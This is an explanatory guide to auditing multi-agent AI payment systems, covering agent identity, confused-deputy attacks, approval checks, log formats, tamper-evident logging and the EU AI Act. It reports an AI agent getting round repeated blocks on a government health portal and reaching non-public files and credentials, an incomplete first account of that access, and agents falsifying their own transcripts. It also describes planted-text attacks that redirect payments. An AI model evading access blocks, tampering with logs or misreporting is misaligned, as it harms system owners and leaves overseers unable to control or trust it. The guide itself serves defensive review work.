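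Builders can combine these parts today, but NIST has not finished its guidance on doing so for agents. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) was still asking what information an agent's identity needs, whether that information should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke agents' keys (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026).

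The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On October 27 NIST published ten design tenets that drew on them. Under the tenets, each agent has an identity separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and the detailed practice guide is still to come. In November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

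The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, wrote in its March response to NIST that agent systems require detailed answers from identity infrastructure that is still maturing. The IETF's work on this infrastructure includes OAuth and WIMSE, a project on identity for software that runs across several systems.

NIST wrote in August that many of the difficulties with agents have existed in identity management for decades. A reviewer can therefore ask for separate accounts, short-lived credentials and recorded grants of permission without waiting for the new guide. If a builder claims to comply with "the NIST standard for agent identity", the reviewer should ask which document they mean.

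### The confused deputy

Even when every credential is valid, the person behind a request may have had no right to make it. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone leads into using its authority to do something they aren't authorised to do themselves.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checked these permissions only when it deployed the agent, and other agents have come to rely on its outputs. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully written requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action.

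The entries in such a log can all be accurate. The procurement agent did approve the payment, with a valid credential and within its permissions. But the log doesn't record where the request came from, so a reviewer can't distinguish the attacker's payments from the company's own.

One defence is to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's. If U is the set of actions the requester may take, A the set the agent may take and G the set the grant covers, the system should allow only

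U ∩ A ∩ G

The agencies' example of an update agent shows why the system must check the user's permissions (U) as well as the agent's (A). An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent is allowed to delete files, so a check of A alone would pass. But the insider isn't allowed to delete firewall logs, so the deletion is outside U and the system should refuse it.

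This check doesn't help when the requester has the authority but the data is false. Suppose the accounts manager tells the payment agent to clear the day's invoices, and one invoice contains a fraudster's account number. The manager is allowed to order payments, the agent is allowed to make them, and the grant covers them, so only a control on the data can stop this payment. NIST also favours a combination of defences. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, policies kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that give the same answer every time.

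A company can also miss these cases because of how it defines an incident. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for incidents in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by text an attacker planted counts as instructed. A company that used this definition for its only incident register would leave out a successful confused-deputy attack.

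### Old permissions and missing grants

Checking permissions only at start-up creates a security risk even without a confused deputy. In another Australian Signals Directorate scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components. The attacker can then reach account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request.

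A reviewer can test for this in a few minutes by starting a run in a test environment, withdrawing the payment agent's permission before it reaches the payment step, and checking whether the payment goes through. If it does, the system is relying on an old decision, and revoking the permission in a real emergency wouldn't stop the agent either.

Delegations also need an end date and a record. The agencies advise against letting agents start unapproved delegations without expiry timers and recorded grant chains. In a hypothetical case, a contractor gives the reading agent temporary write access to the supplier database in March for a data import, and the agent still has that access after the import ends. In October, it changes a supplier's bank account in response to a request in an email. The reviewer can identify the credential and the agent, but the contractor has left and nobody recorded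 the grant.

To find such cases before they cause problems, the reviewer can export every live credential and flag as a gap any that has no matching grant with a named person, a purpose and an expiry date.

The company also needs the history of each grant, because permissions may have changed since the action. After an audit-log failure, for example, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest update for some kinds of record, including API keys and service accounts. A customer investigating an older action might therefore not have been able to tell what a key permitted at the time.

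### An approved payment that changed

The Calder Print payment needed the accounts manager's approval. Suppose the payment interface sends approved payments at 16:00 each day and lets the payment agent edit them until then.

| Time | Event (constructed) |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The accounts manager approves $6,200 to Calder Print, account ending 4417 |
| 13:30 | An email arrives with a "corrected invoice" for $8,900, payable to an account ending 9052 |
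| 13:34 | The orchestrator treats it as a correction to an invoice that has already passed its checks, and the payment agent edits the payment |
| 16:00 | The interface sends $8,900 to the account ending 9052 |

The interface stores approval as a yes or no on the payment's record, and editing the payment doesn't reset it. The final log entry contains the invoice number, the manager's name and the word "approved". A reviewer who checks only that every payment above $5,000 has an approval will pass this payment, but comparing the approved amount and account with the executed ones will reveal the mismatch.

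Tying the approval to the contents of the payment fixes this. When the manager approves, ordinary code computes a fingerprint (a short value that changes if the data changes) from the supplier, invoice number, amount, currency and account. The interface computes the fingerprint again just before sending the money and stops if the two differ. To test this, the reviewer can change each of the five fields in turn after approval and check that the interface refuses the payment each time.

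The fingerprint doesn't prove that the manager saw the same details. The orchestrator's summary could contain the genuine account number while the payment request contains another. It is safer for ordinary code to fill in the approval page directly from the payment request. The company should also keep a copy of the page as the manager saw it.

### Whether the approver was paying attention

A correct approval page is of little use if nobody reads it. The time approvers take and the share of requests they refuse give some indication of whether they do. Suppose the manager received 400 requests over three months, refused none and took a median of five seconds per request. Five seconds isn't enough to open a PDF and compare account numbers, but it might be enough if ordinary code had already compared them and the page displayed the result.

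The lack of refusals is also ambiguous. If each request independently had a 1% chance of being wrong and the manager caught every error, the chance of no refusals in 400 would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. So either fewer than 1% of the requests were wrong or the manager missed some.

Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations. With the company's permission, the reviewer inserts 20 requests with a wrong account number over several weeks, with a block to prevent payment. If the manager refuses 12, the approval step caught 60% of the errors. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, but this is still much better evidence than a policy document stating that a person reviews every large payment.

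Asking people to approve more actions can make them review each one less carefully. At two minutes each, 200 requests a day would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's August post, which lists "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" among poor practices, along with credential sharing. @IT reports that NIST compares the problem to the fatigue of people who get too many login prompts and accept them by reflex.

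NIST's post describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan. For the invoice system, the plan could cover payments up to $5,000 to accounts on file, with a daily total of $40,000. The manager would then see only payments outside the plan. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

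### Authority across organisations

Tracing an action often requires another company's records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps and the customer holds the logs of its own identity and data systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but this division is a sensible starting point for a contract.

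| Organisation | Records it should keep |
|---|---|
| Company that uses the agent | Grants, tokens issued, tasks, approvals and what each approver saw |
| Vendor that runs the agent | Steps of each run, model version, tool calls and changes to credentials |
| Owner of the system the agent acts on, such as a bank | Identity presented, request received, decision and time |

The records also need a shared identifier, or the reviewer will again have to match them by time. The system's owner should keep its log where the agent can't access it, so that the reviewer can check the agent's own account against it.

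Tracing who authorised an action is harder still when the agent comes from outside the company. NIST's February project excluded external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. If a supplier's agent contacts the invoice system about a late payment, the company has to decide for itself what proof of authority to require.

In one Australian incident, a single organisation held most of the evidence. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had been researching public spending on medicines, met repeated blocks and found a way around them. He said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individuals. OpenAI apologised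 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation.

OpenAI had given the agent its research task, but only the portal's owner could authorise access to the non-public files. A trace that ended with the person who set the task would therefore have identified someone who could not authorise what the agent did.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the access late. OpenAI found the June 18 access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. It notified the agency on September 10, 84 days after the access, by email to a public mailbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agency's security team first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. Cyprus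 Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access.

The first account was also incomplete. Information Age found that OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's later statement, which lists credentials among the items the model retrieved. An owner with its own complete log could have used it to check the email.

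That is possible only if the log still exists. Entries kept for 60 days would have been deleted more than three weeks before the email arrived, and entries kept for 90 days would have had about a week left. TechRadar cites another case where Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by one of its models. A reviewer should compare the retention period with delays this long. The reviewer can also send a practice notice to the company's public security address and time how long it takes to reach someone who can revoke a credential.

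## Checking what the system records

The reviewer can trace a payment back to an invoice and a person only if there is a record of every step in between. Even huge logs can lack the field that links a payment to its cause, so the reviewer should decide which fields are necessary before opening the logs.

### Fields for each kind of step

The table lists a reasonable minimum for the invoice system to record. It has only one field for authority, the credential identifier, because a reviewer can use it to find the token and the grant behind it.

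| Kind of step | Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Run identifier | Which invoice was the system working on? |
| Every step | Identifiers of this step and of the step that started it | What led to this step? |
| Every step | Start and end time | In what order did things happen? |
| Every step | Component and its version | Which agent or program took the step? |
| Every step | Result or error | Did the step succeed? |
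| Model call | Model requested and model that answered | Which model produced this text? |
| Model call | Version of the instructions | What limits had the builders set at the time? |
| Model call | Context, with the origin of each part | What could have influenced the output? |
| Model call | Output | What did the model return? |
| Tool call | Tool's name and the version of its description | Which function ran, and what text about it did the agent receive? |
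| Tool call | Inputs and result | What data left the agent, and what came back? |
| Tool call | Credential identifier | On whose authority did the agent call the tool? |
| Tool call | Policy version and decision | Which rule allowed or blocked the call? |
| Tool call | Outside system's reference number | Which entry in the bank's records matches this call? |
| Memory write | Entry identifier, writer and taint label | Who added this note, and did a stranger's text influence it? |
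| Memory read | Identifiers of the entries returned | Which notes entered the context? |
| Message between agents | Sender and recipient | Which agents communicated? |
| Message between agents | Instruction and data, in separate fields | What did the sender ask for, and with which values? |
| Approval | Approver and decision | Who decided, and what was the answer? |
| Approval | Copy of the page and fingerprint of the payment | What did the person see, and what did they approve? |
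| Approval | Time the request appeared and time of the decision | How long did the person take? |

The versions are easy to overlook. Suppose the company raises the approval limit to $10,000 on 3 June and restores it to $5,000 a week later. In August, a reviewer finds a $7,400 payment made on 5 June without approval. If the payment's record doesn't include the policy version, the control will appear to have failed.

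Someone can reassign a version label to new contents, so the record should also include a fingerprint of the contents. The company has to keep the old versions because nobody can recover the text of an instruction from its fingerprint.

### How identifiers join the steps

When an email arrives, the orchestrator creates a run identifier and includes it with each assignment. Every component logs the run identifier, an identifier for its own step, and one for the parent, which is the step that started it. In this version of the Northgate run, a scheduled job sends approved payments at 16:00.

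| Step (constructed) | Run | Step | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator receives the email | N-0412 | 1 | None |
| Reading agent reads the PDF | N-0412 | 2 | 1 |
| Checking agent compares the accounts | N-0412 | 3 | 1 |
| Payment agent requests the payment | N-0412 | 4 | 1 |
| Scheduled job sends the payment | B-0077 | 1 | None |

The trace breaks at the last row. The job collects all the approved payments in the queue and starts its own run, so the step that moved the money has no link to the invoice. Ordinary code can restore the link by writing "N-0412, step 4" into the payment request, and the job can copy it into its log. A job that sends 30 payments has to record 30 links, which a single parent field can't hold.

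Even in an unbroken trace, the parent field records only which step started each step. Steps 2, 3 and 4 all have step 1 as their parent because the orchestrator started them. Step 3 used the account number from step 2, but the table doesn't show this, so the record also needs the identifiers of the data that each step used and produced.

Traces can break in several other places:

- At a vendor's service, the company's identifiers usually stop. The search firm has its own logs with its own numbering, so the company should store the firm's reference for each query or agree by contract that the firm will store the company's.
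- A later trace ends at a note from an earlier run, unless the note carries the identifier of the step that wrote it.
- A component that restarts after a crash may create a new run identifier for an invoice that it had half finished.
- Many tracing tools can save money by keeping only a sample of traces. If the system keeps one in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that the trace of a disputed payment no longer exists.

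The reviewer can find many of these breaks with two searches, one for steps whose parent matches no record and one for runs that don't begin with an incoming email. The second search would find B-0077.

### One step in OpenTelemetry's format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation from start to finish, and spans that share an identifier form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the field names for agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to a model.

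The span below records the checking agent's work on Northgate's invoice, using field names from the spring of 2026. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.

| Field | Value (constructed) |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | invoke_agent |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | vendor-x |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | Checking agent |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | 2026-05-01 |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | N-0412 |
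| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | supplier-database |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | model-a |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | model-a-0415 |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 2,310 |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 40 |

The separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered are useful because a vendor can reassign a short name such as "model-a" to a new version. The recorded provider name is less reliable. According to the conventions, it may not be the actual provider's, since some platforms forward requests to other companies' models.

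From this span, a reviewer would learn that the checking agent ran and returned 40 tokens, but not whether the accounts matched. The fields for the model's input, output and standing instructions stay empty unless the builders turn them on. The field for tool definitions does too, because the definitions can be long and the conventions advise against recording them by default. Even with these fields on, the logging software may shorten the text. If it cuts off the end of a long invoice, the account number may be lost.

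The conventions always require only two fields for an agent's run, the operation and the provider. Builders need to fill in many of the others only when the value is available or applicable. A system can therefore follow the conventions closely and still record very little that would explain a payment. The standard list of operations includes tool calls and retrieval but not approvals or memory writes, so builders have to add their own records for those.

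The names also change. The conventions still have the status "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and release 1.41 changed how tools name their spans. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of August 21.

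OpenTelemetry tells makers of older logging software to keep the old names as the default to avoid disrupting existing users. The orchestrator could therefore use one name for the provider while the payment agent uses another, and a search for either name would miss the other component's records. The reviewer should ask which version each component uses before concluding that records are missing.

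### The same step in PROV

A span describes an operation, while PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes where data came from. Its three core classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible for the activities). An "agent" in PROV can therefore be a person, such as the accounts manager.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended the standard to AI agents. They added classes for the AI agent, its tool calls, its model calls, the prompts and the responses, and kept PROV's own relations between them. The account comparison would look like this:

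| From (constructed) | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | used | Invoice details from the reading agent |
| Account check | used | Northgate's record in the supplier database |
| Account check | wasInformedBy | Model call that requested the check |
| Account check | wasAssociatedWith | Checking agent |
| Result "match" | wasGeneratedBy | Account check |
| Result "match" | wasAttributedTo | Checking agent |

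Each row is a link in a graph that can extend over many runs. A reviewer can follow the graph backwards from a payment to a PDF, or forwards from a piece of bad data. If the note "Northgate has changed banks" turns out to be false, a forward search will find every payment whose context contained it, which is hard to do with separate traces.

Souza and colleagues tested the idea on a workflow modelled on one that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US is developing for a metal 3D printer. A physics model simulates the options for the next layer, an analysis routine scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, so a mistake can affect every later layer. The researchers give five example queries. One traces a faulty decision back to the sensor data and then finds the later results it affected.

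They call this evaluation preliminary and don't report how many steps their software missed or how much it slowed the workflow. The software depends on builders to mark each tool's code and route each model call through a wrapper, so a tool that someone forgot to mark would be missing from the graph. For each agent, the software stored only an identifier and a name, although the PROV-AGENT model can also record model and tool versions.

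*From Agent Traces to Trust* compares PROV's relations with those that agents need. PROV's relations for using, generating and deriving data work for agents as they are. PROV has weaker forms of some others, such as one step triggering another or a new fact invalidating an old one. A more basic limit is that PROV has no direct way to record that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that requires comparing their contents. If the checking agent had returned "match" for two different account numbers, all six rows in the table would be unchanged.

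The company doesn't have to choose between the two formats. If each span includes the identifiers of the data it used and produced, software can build a PROV graph from the spans. For a first review, those identifiers are more important than the format.

### Starting from the payments

Checking each log entry won't reveal events that the system failed to log, such as a payment that left no entry. To test whether the log is complete, a reviewer has to start from the outcomes in a record that the agents don't produce and check that each one has a log entry.

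To check payments, the reviewer starts with the company's ledger after it has been reconciled with the bank statement. For every payment in a period, the reviewer uses the bank's confirmation number to find the trace, then follows it back to the source document and to the authority for the payment. A link counts only if it leads to something that still exists, so an identifier for a PDF the company has deleted doesn't count.

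| Result for one quarter (constructed) | Payments | Share of all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| In the ledger | 400 | 100% |
| Have a trace | 388 | 97% |
| Have a trace that leads to both the source document and the authority | 291 | 73% |

The trace is complete for only 73% of payments. Of the other 109, 97 have a trace that ends early and 12 have none. The builders could truthfully report that they log 97% of payments, but 73% is the figure to use for a claim that the company can explain its payments.

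A reviewer who started from the log would have found 388 traces and reported that 291 of them, or 75%, were complete. That is close to the right figure, but the reviewer would have missed the 12 payments missing from the log, which may be the most important ones. A clerk may have made them by hand, which would be harmless if the ledger recorded it. They could also have come from a second program that uses the payment agent's credential.

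Matching all 400 payments is worthwhile because a computer can do it in seconds. A reviewer who picked 20 payments at random from the ledger would have about a 54% chance of missing all 12. Following the links to documents and grants may take more manual work, so a random sample is reasonable for that step, as long as the reviewer draws it from the ledger.

The reviewer can also start from the traces and look for each payment in the ledger. If a trace ends in a confirmation number but the ledger shows no payment, that could explain why Northgate is still waiting for its money. Other sinks have outside records too. The mail server has a list of sent messages, and most databases can keep a history of changes. The reviewer can use that history to check whether every change to a supplier's bank account has a trace.

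Microsoft 365 Copilot has had this kind of gap. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that it sometimes returned information from a file without a matching entry in the customer's audit log. Korman gives his own account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that he found the flaw by chance, that Microsoft fixed it, and that he went public after Microsoft said it wouldn't tell customers. The OECD's incident record, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), mentions no specific harm.

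A customer who read only the audit log would have had no reason to suspect that entries were missing. They were found because someone knew that Copilot had opened a file and then looked for the entry. A reviewer can do this deliberately by performing each action that the documentation lists as logged and checking that an entry appears. Datadog Security Labs tested Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, this way and found that some administrative changes to agents that Microsoft had documented as logged produced no entry.

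### Protecting the log from changes

A complete log is of little value if the agents can edit it. During the July 2026 attack, some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. The component that carries out an action should therefore write the log entry, not the agent that requested the action. In the invoice system, the payment interface would log the amount it sent. The payment agent's own description is also worth keeping, but only to compare with the interface's entry.

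The log should be in separate storage, under an account that neither the agents nor the builders control. Components should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The reviewer can test this by trying to change an entry with each agent's credential, and then with the credential of the engineer who runs the system.

A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a fingerprint of some data, and the chain computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous hash. Real systems use hash functions that make it impractical to find a second text with the same hash. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder.

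| Entry (constructed) | Payment | Sum before dividing by 997 | Hash | Hash if someone changes entry 2 to $8,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,400 | 7 × 0 + 7,400 = 7,400 | 421 | 421 |
| 2 | $3,200 | 7 × 421 + 3,200 = 6,147 | 165 | 180 |
| 3 | $6,200 | 7 × 165 + 6,200 = 7,355 | 376 | 481 |

Changing the second payment changes its hash and the next one, so the stored values 165 and 376 no longer match. But someone who controls the whole log can replace them with 180 and 481. They can also delete the last entry, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The company can guard against both by sending the latest hash every day to an outside party, such as its auditor. If someone rewrites the log after that, the new chain won't contain the auditor's value.

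A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the system never logged. If the system had not logged the $3,200 payment, the chain would have gone directly from $7,400 to $6,200, with hashes of 421 and 174, and every check would have passed. Only the comparison with the ledger would have exposed the missing payment. The chain also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start.

### Full text, redacted text or hashes

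The builders also have to decide how much of the text from each model call to keep. Logging the full context gives the reviewer the most evidence, but it also creates a second copy of any sensitive company data in that context. OpenTelemetry's conventions warn that the recorded messages are likely to contain personal information.

| What the log keeps | What it allows later | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
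| Full text | Reading exactly what the model received | A large store of sensitive data |
| Hash only | Confirming that a copy from elsewhere is identical | Useless if no copy survives |
| Redacted text | Following the general course of a run | May lack the value in dispute |
| Redacted text with keyed hashes | Checking whether two hidden values are the same | Someone has to protect the key |

Redaction can remove information the reviewer needs. If a model changed one digit of Northgate's account number and the log contains only "[account number]", the reviewer can't find the step where it changed. Replacing each number with a keyed hash, which is computed from the number and a secret key, makes the change visible because a different number gives a different hash. An ordinary hash would also show the change, but an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary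 computer can hash them all in minutes to find the one that matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

The cost of storing these records depends on their volume. If each invoice takes 20 model calls with an average context of 80 kilobytes, the record for one invoice is 1.6 megabytes. At 150 invoices a week, the company would store about 12.5 gigabytes a year, which costs very little. A service with a million such runs a day would add 1.6 terabytes daily. Much of that text is repeated, so the service can store each document once and log a reference to it.

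The company has strong reasons to keep the full text for the invoice system, because the volume is low and a wrong payment is expensive. It could keep the text in a restricted store, let investigators open it only for a stated reason, and put references and keyed hashes in the general log. With the text outside the hash chain, the company could delete someone's personal data without breaking the chain. The keyed hash may still count as personal data while the company has the key, so the company should ask its data protection adviser about this before designing the log.

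### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and border control, and safety components in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to the invoice system. It would probably apply to a similar system that screened job applicants.

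- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after release and in use. The article sets specific minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.
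- Article 19 applies to providers, meaning the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions under EU rules on internal governance keep them as part of their existing records.

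These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I.

Some systems will have more time to comply or fewer duties. A system already on the market before the rules apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For some products, the European Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Article 26, where another EU law gives equal protection.

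Six months is a low minimum for a system with memory. If a note from January influences a payment in September, the company may already have deleted the record of who wrote the note. The phrase "under their control" could also mean that neither the vendor nor its customer keeps some of the logs. In a guide to the Act, the software company Flux Point Studios points out that a system often outlasts the contract with the vendor that hosts it, so relying on the vendor alone for logs is risky. The contract should require the vendor to give the customer a copy of the logs before the contract ends.

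Article 12 leaves most of the detail to standards, which were still unfinished at last report. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging for AI systems, will set common requirements and a shared model for the information in logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still listed it at that stage in September. The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists it as not harmonised, with a publication date of 30 May 2027. Until the EU adopts a harmonised standard for logging, builders can't use one to gain a legal presumption that their logs comply with Article 12.

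## Reconstructing runs to test whether the records explain them

Even if a system logs every field the reviewer asked for, the records may not be enough to explain a payment. To test this, the reviewer picks real actions and tries to explain them from the records alone. In one exercise, the reviewer starts from an outcome and works back to its causes, and in the other, starts from an input and finds everything it affected.

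### From a wrong payment back to its cause

Suppose a supplier, Alder Signs, tells the company that it overpaid an invoice. The invoice listed $4,120 of goods and a $1,000 credit for returned items, so the company owed $3,120. The system paid $4,120 without a person's approval because the amount was below the approval limit.

The reviewer starts from the ledger and asks at each step where the amount came from.

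| Record (constructed) | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Ledger and bank statement | $4,120 to Alder on 9 June, with a confirmation number |
| Payment interface's log | A request for $4,120 from the payment agent in run A-0588, under the finance director's standing grant |
| Orchestrator's message to the payment agent | "Pay the attached invoice", with the amount $4,120 |
| Checking agent's output | "Checks passed, pay $4,120" |
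| Checking agent's context | The invoice details, with $3,120 due, and a shared note: "Alder settles credits separately, pay the goods total" |
| The note's own record | The checking agent wrote it on 14 March, in run A-0391 |
| Context of run A-0391 | An email in which Alder promises to refund the credit on one order by bank transfer |

The checking agent had the correct amount in its context but output the wrong one, so the reading agent and the payment agent are not at fault. The likely cause is the note, which restated a remark about one order as a rule for all orders. The records show that the note was in the context, but not that it changed the amount.

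The reviewer should decide what counts as failure before starting, because a helpful engineer can fill almost any hole. Suppose the note had no recorded author, and an engineer said that it must have come from Alder's email in March. The engineer may well be right, but the reconstruction has still failed, because the company couldn't explain the payment if that engineer left. It also fails if:

- the reviewer can match two records only by their times
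- the company has deleted a record, or nobody can open it
- a value changes and no record shows where
- the only explanation for a step is the agent's own description of it

Someone who did not build the system should reconstruct the run, within a time limit. If explaining one payment takes four days, the company won't be able to explain fifty after an incident.

### From an email forward to everything it affected

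The forward exercise could start from Alder's email in March. The reviewer searches for every run whose context contained the resulting note and finds 11 Alder invoices. Eight had no credit, and the system paid them correctly. Of the three with credits, it overpaid two and paid one correctly. The company therefore has a second, previously unnoticed overpayment to recover.

Besides finding the payments, the reviewer has to repeat the search for each note, message and database change that the affected runs produced, until nothing new turns up. Suppose that in one of the 11 runs the checking agent wrote another note: "Alder: used goods total, as usual". If the company deleted only the March note, this one would remain and could cause the same mistake.

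Reviewers can't easily tell whether the resulting list is complete, but they can test the search on an outcome whose history they already know. If the forward search from the March email misses the payment of 9 June, some links can be followed in only one direction.

### How many actions to reconstruct

In the constructed quarter, only 73% of payments had a complete trace, so the reviewer knows without sampling that the records fall short. If the builders repair the broken links so that every payment has a complete trace, someone still has to read each trace to judge whether it explains the payment. At an hour each, 400 payments would take about ten working weeks, so the reviewer takes a random sample.

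Say the reviewer picks 59 payments and can reconstruct all of them. If the records failed to explain 5% of payments, each pick would have a 95% chance of being one that they do explain. The chance of 59 such picks in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. A result this good would therefore be unlikely if the true failure rate were 5% or more, and the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that it is below about 5%. The number 59 comes from solving 0.95ⁿ = 0.05:

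n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

which rounds up to 59. To support a limit of 1%, the reviewer would need 299 successful reconstructions and no failures.

If one of the 59 fails, the limit rises to about 8%. A sample of 93 with one failure would bring it back to 5%. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) recommends reporting such rates with a Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval, two standard ways to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion. For no failures in 59, the usual two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval goes up to about 6%, because it allows for error in both directions. The reviewer should state which kind of limit the report uses.

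The calculation works only if the sample is random, so it doesn't apply if the builders choose the payments or the reviewer skips runs that look messy. A sample from one week is also weak evidence about a week in which the system used a different model.

Rare, high-impact actions need a separate check. Suppose the system takes 4,000 actions a year that affect payments, and 20 of these change the bank account on file for a supplier. A random sample of 59 actions has about a 74% chance of containing none of the 20. The sample would therefore probably pass even if the records explained none of these changes, each of which can redirect all later payments to that supplier. The reviewer should reconstruct all 20. If a high-impact group is too large for that, the reviewer can draw a separate sample of 59 from it.

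### Contracts that software can check on every run

Software can check some properties of every run, which leaves the reviewer more time for questions that need judgement. Paduraru and colleagues propose a format for this called Message-Action Traces. The record of each step contains:

- the step number, the agent and its role
- a filtered summary of the system's state
- the action and its result
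- links to the evidence behind the action
- the contracts that applied, and whether the step met them

A contract here is a condition that code can evaluate as true or false. Step contracts apply to a single record, and trace contracts apply to a whole run or to the part completed so far. One of the paper's templates requires a verification step shortly before any outside action with side effects. Another catches loops by requiring the amount of unfinished work to fall at least once within a set number of steps. When a contract fails, the software records the first step that broke it.

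For the invoice system, one contract could be "the amount in the payment request equals the amount due on the invoice". This contract would have failed in run A-0588 and pointed to the checking agent's output, but not to the March note, where the problem started. It would also have helped only if someone had thought of it in advance.

The framework also uses contracts in testing. Software looks for the smallest realistic change, such as a reworded email or a delayed tool response, that makes a run break a contract. Testers can also inject a fault, such as an outdated search result, and check whether the system detects it and recovers.

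Contracts work best for exact conditions. To deal with false statements that spread from one agent to another, the paper splits a run's final response into separate claims and checks each against the evidence in the trace. If there are J claims, it calculates two rates:

H_rate = unsupported claims ÷ J

H_prop = unsupported claims that later steps used ÷ J

A reviewer can apply the same calculation to the checking agent's report, because the orchestrator acts on it.

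| Claim in the report (constructed) | Evidence in the trace | Supported | Used later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder is a registered company | Page from the search firm | Yes | Yes |
| The bank account matches | Record in the supplier database | Yes | Yes |
| Alder settles all credits separately | An email about one order | No | Yes |
| The amount to pay is $4,120 | Invoice with $3,120 due | No | Yes |
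| Alder usually invoices monthly | None | No | No |

Three of the five claims are unsupported, so H_rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Later steps used two of those three, so H_prop is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. The remark about monthly invoices may be false, but it had no effect on the payment.

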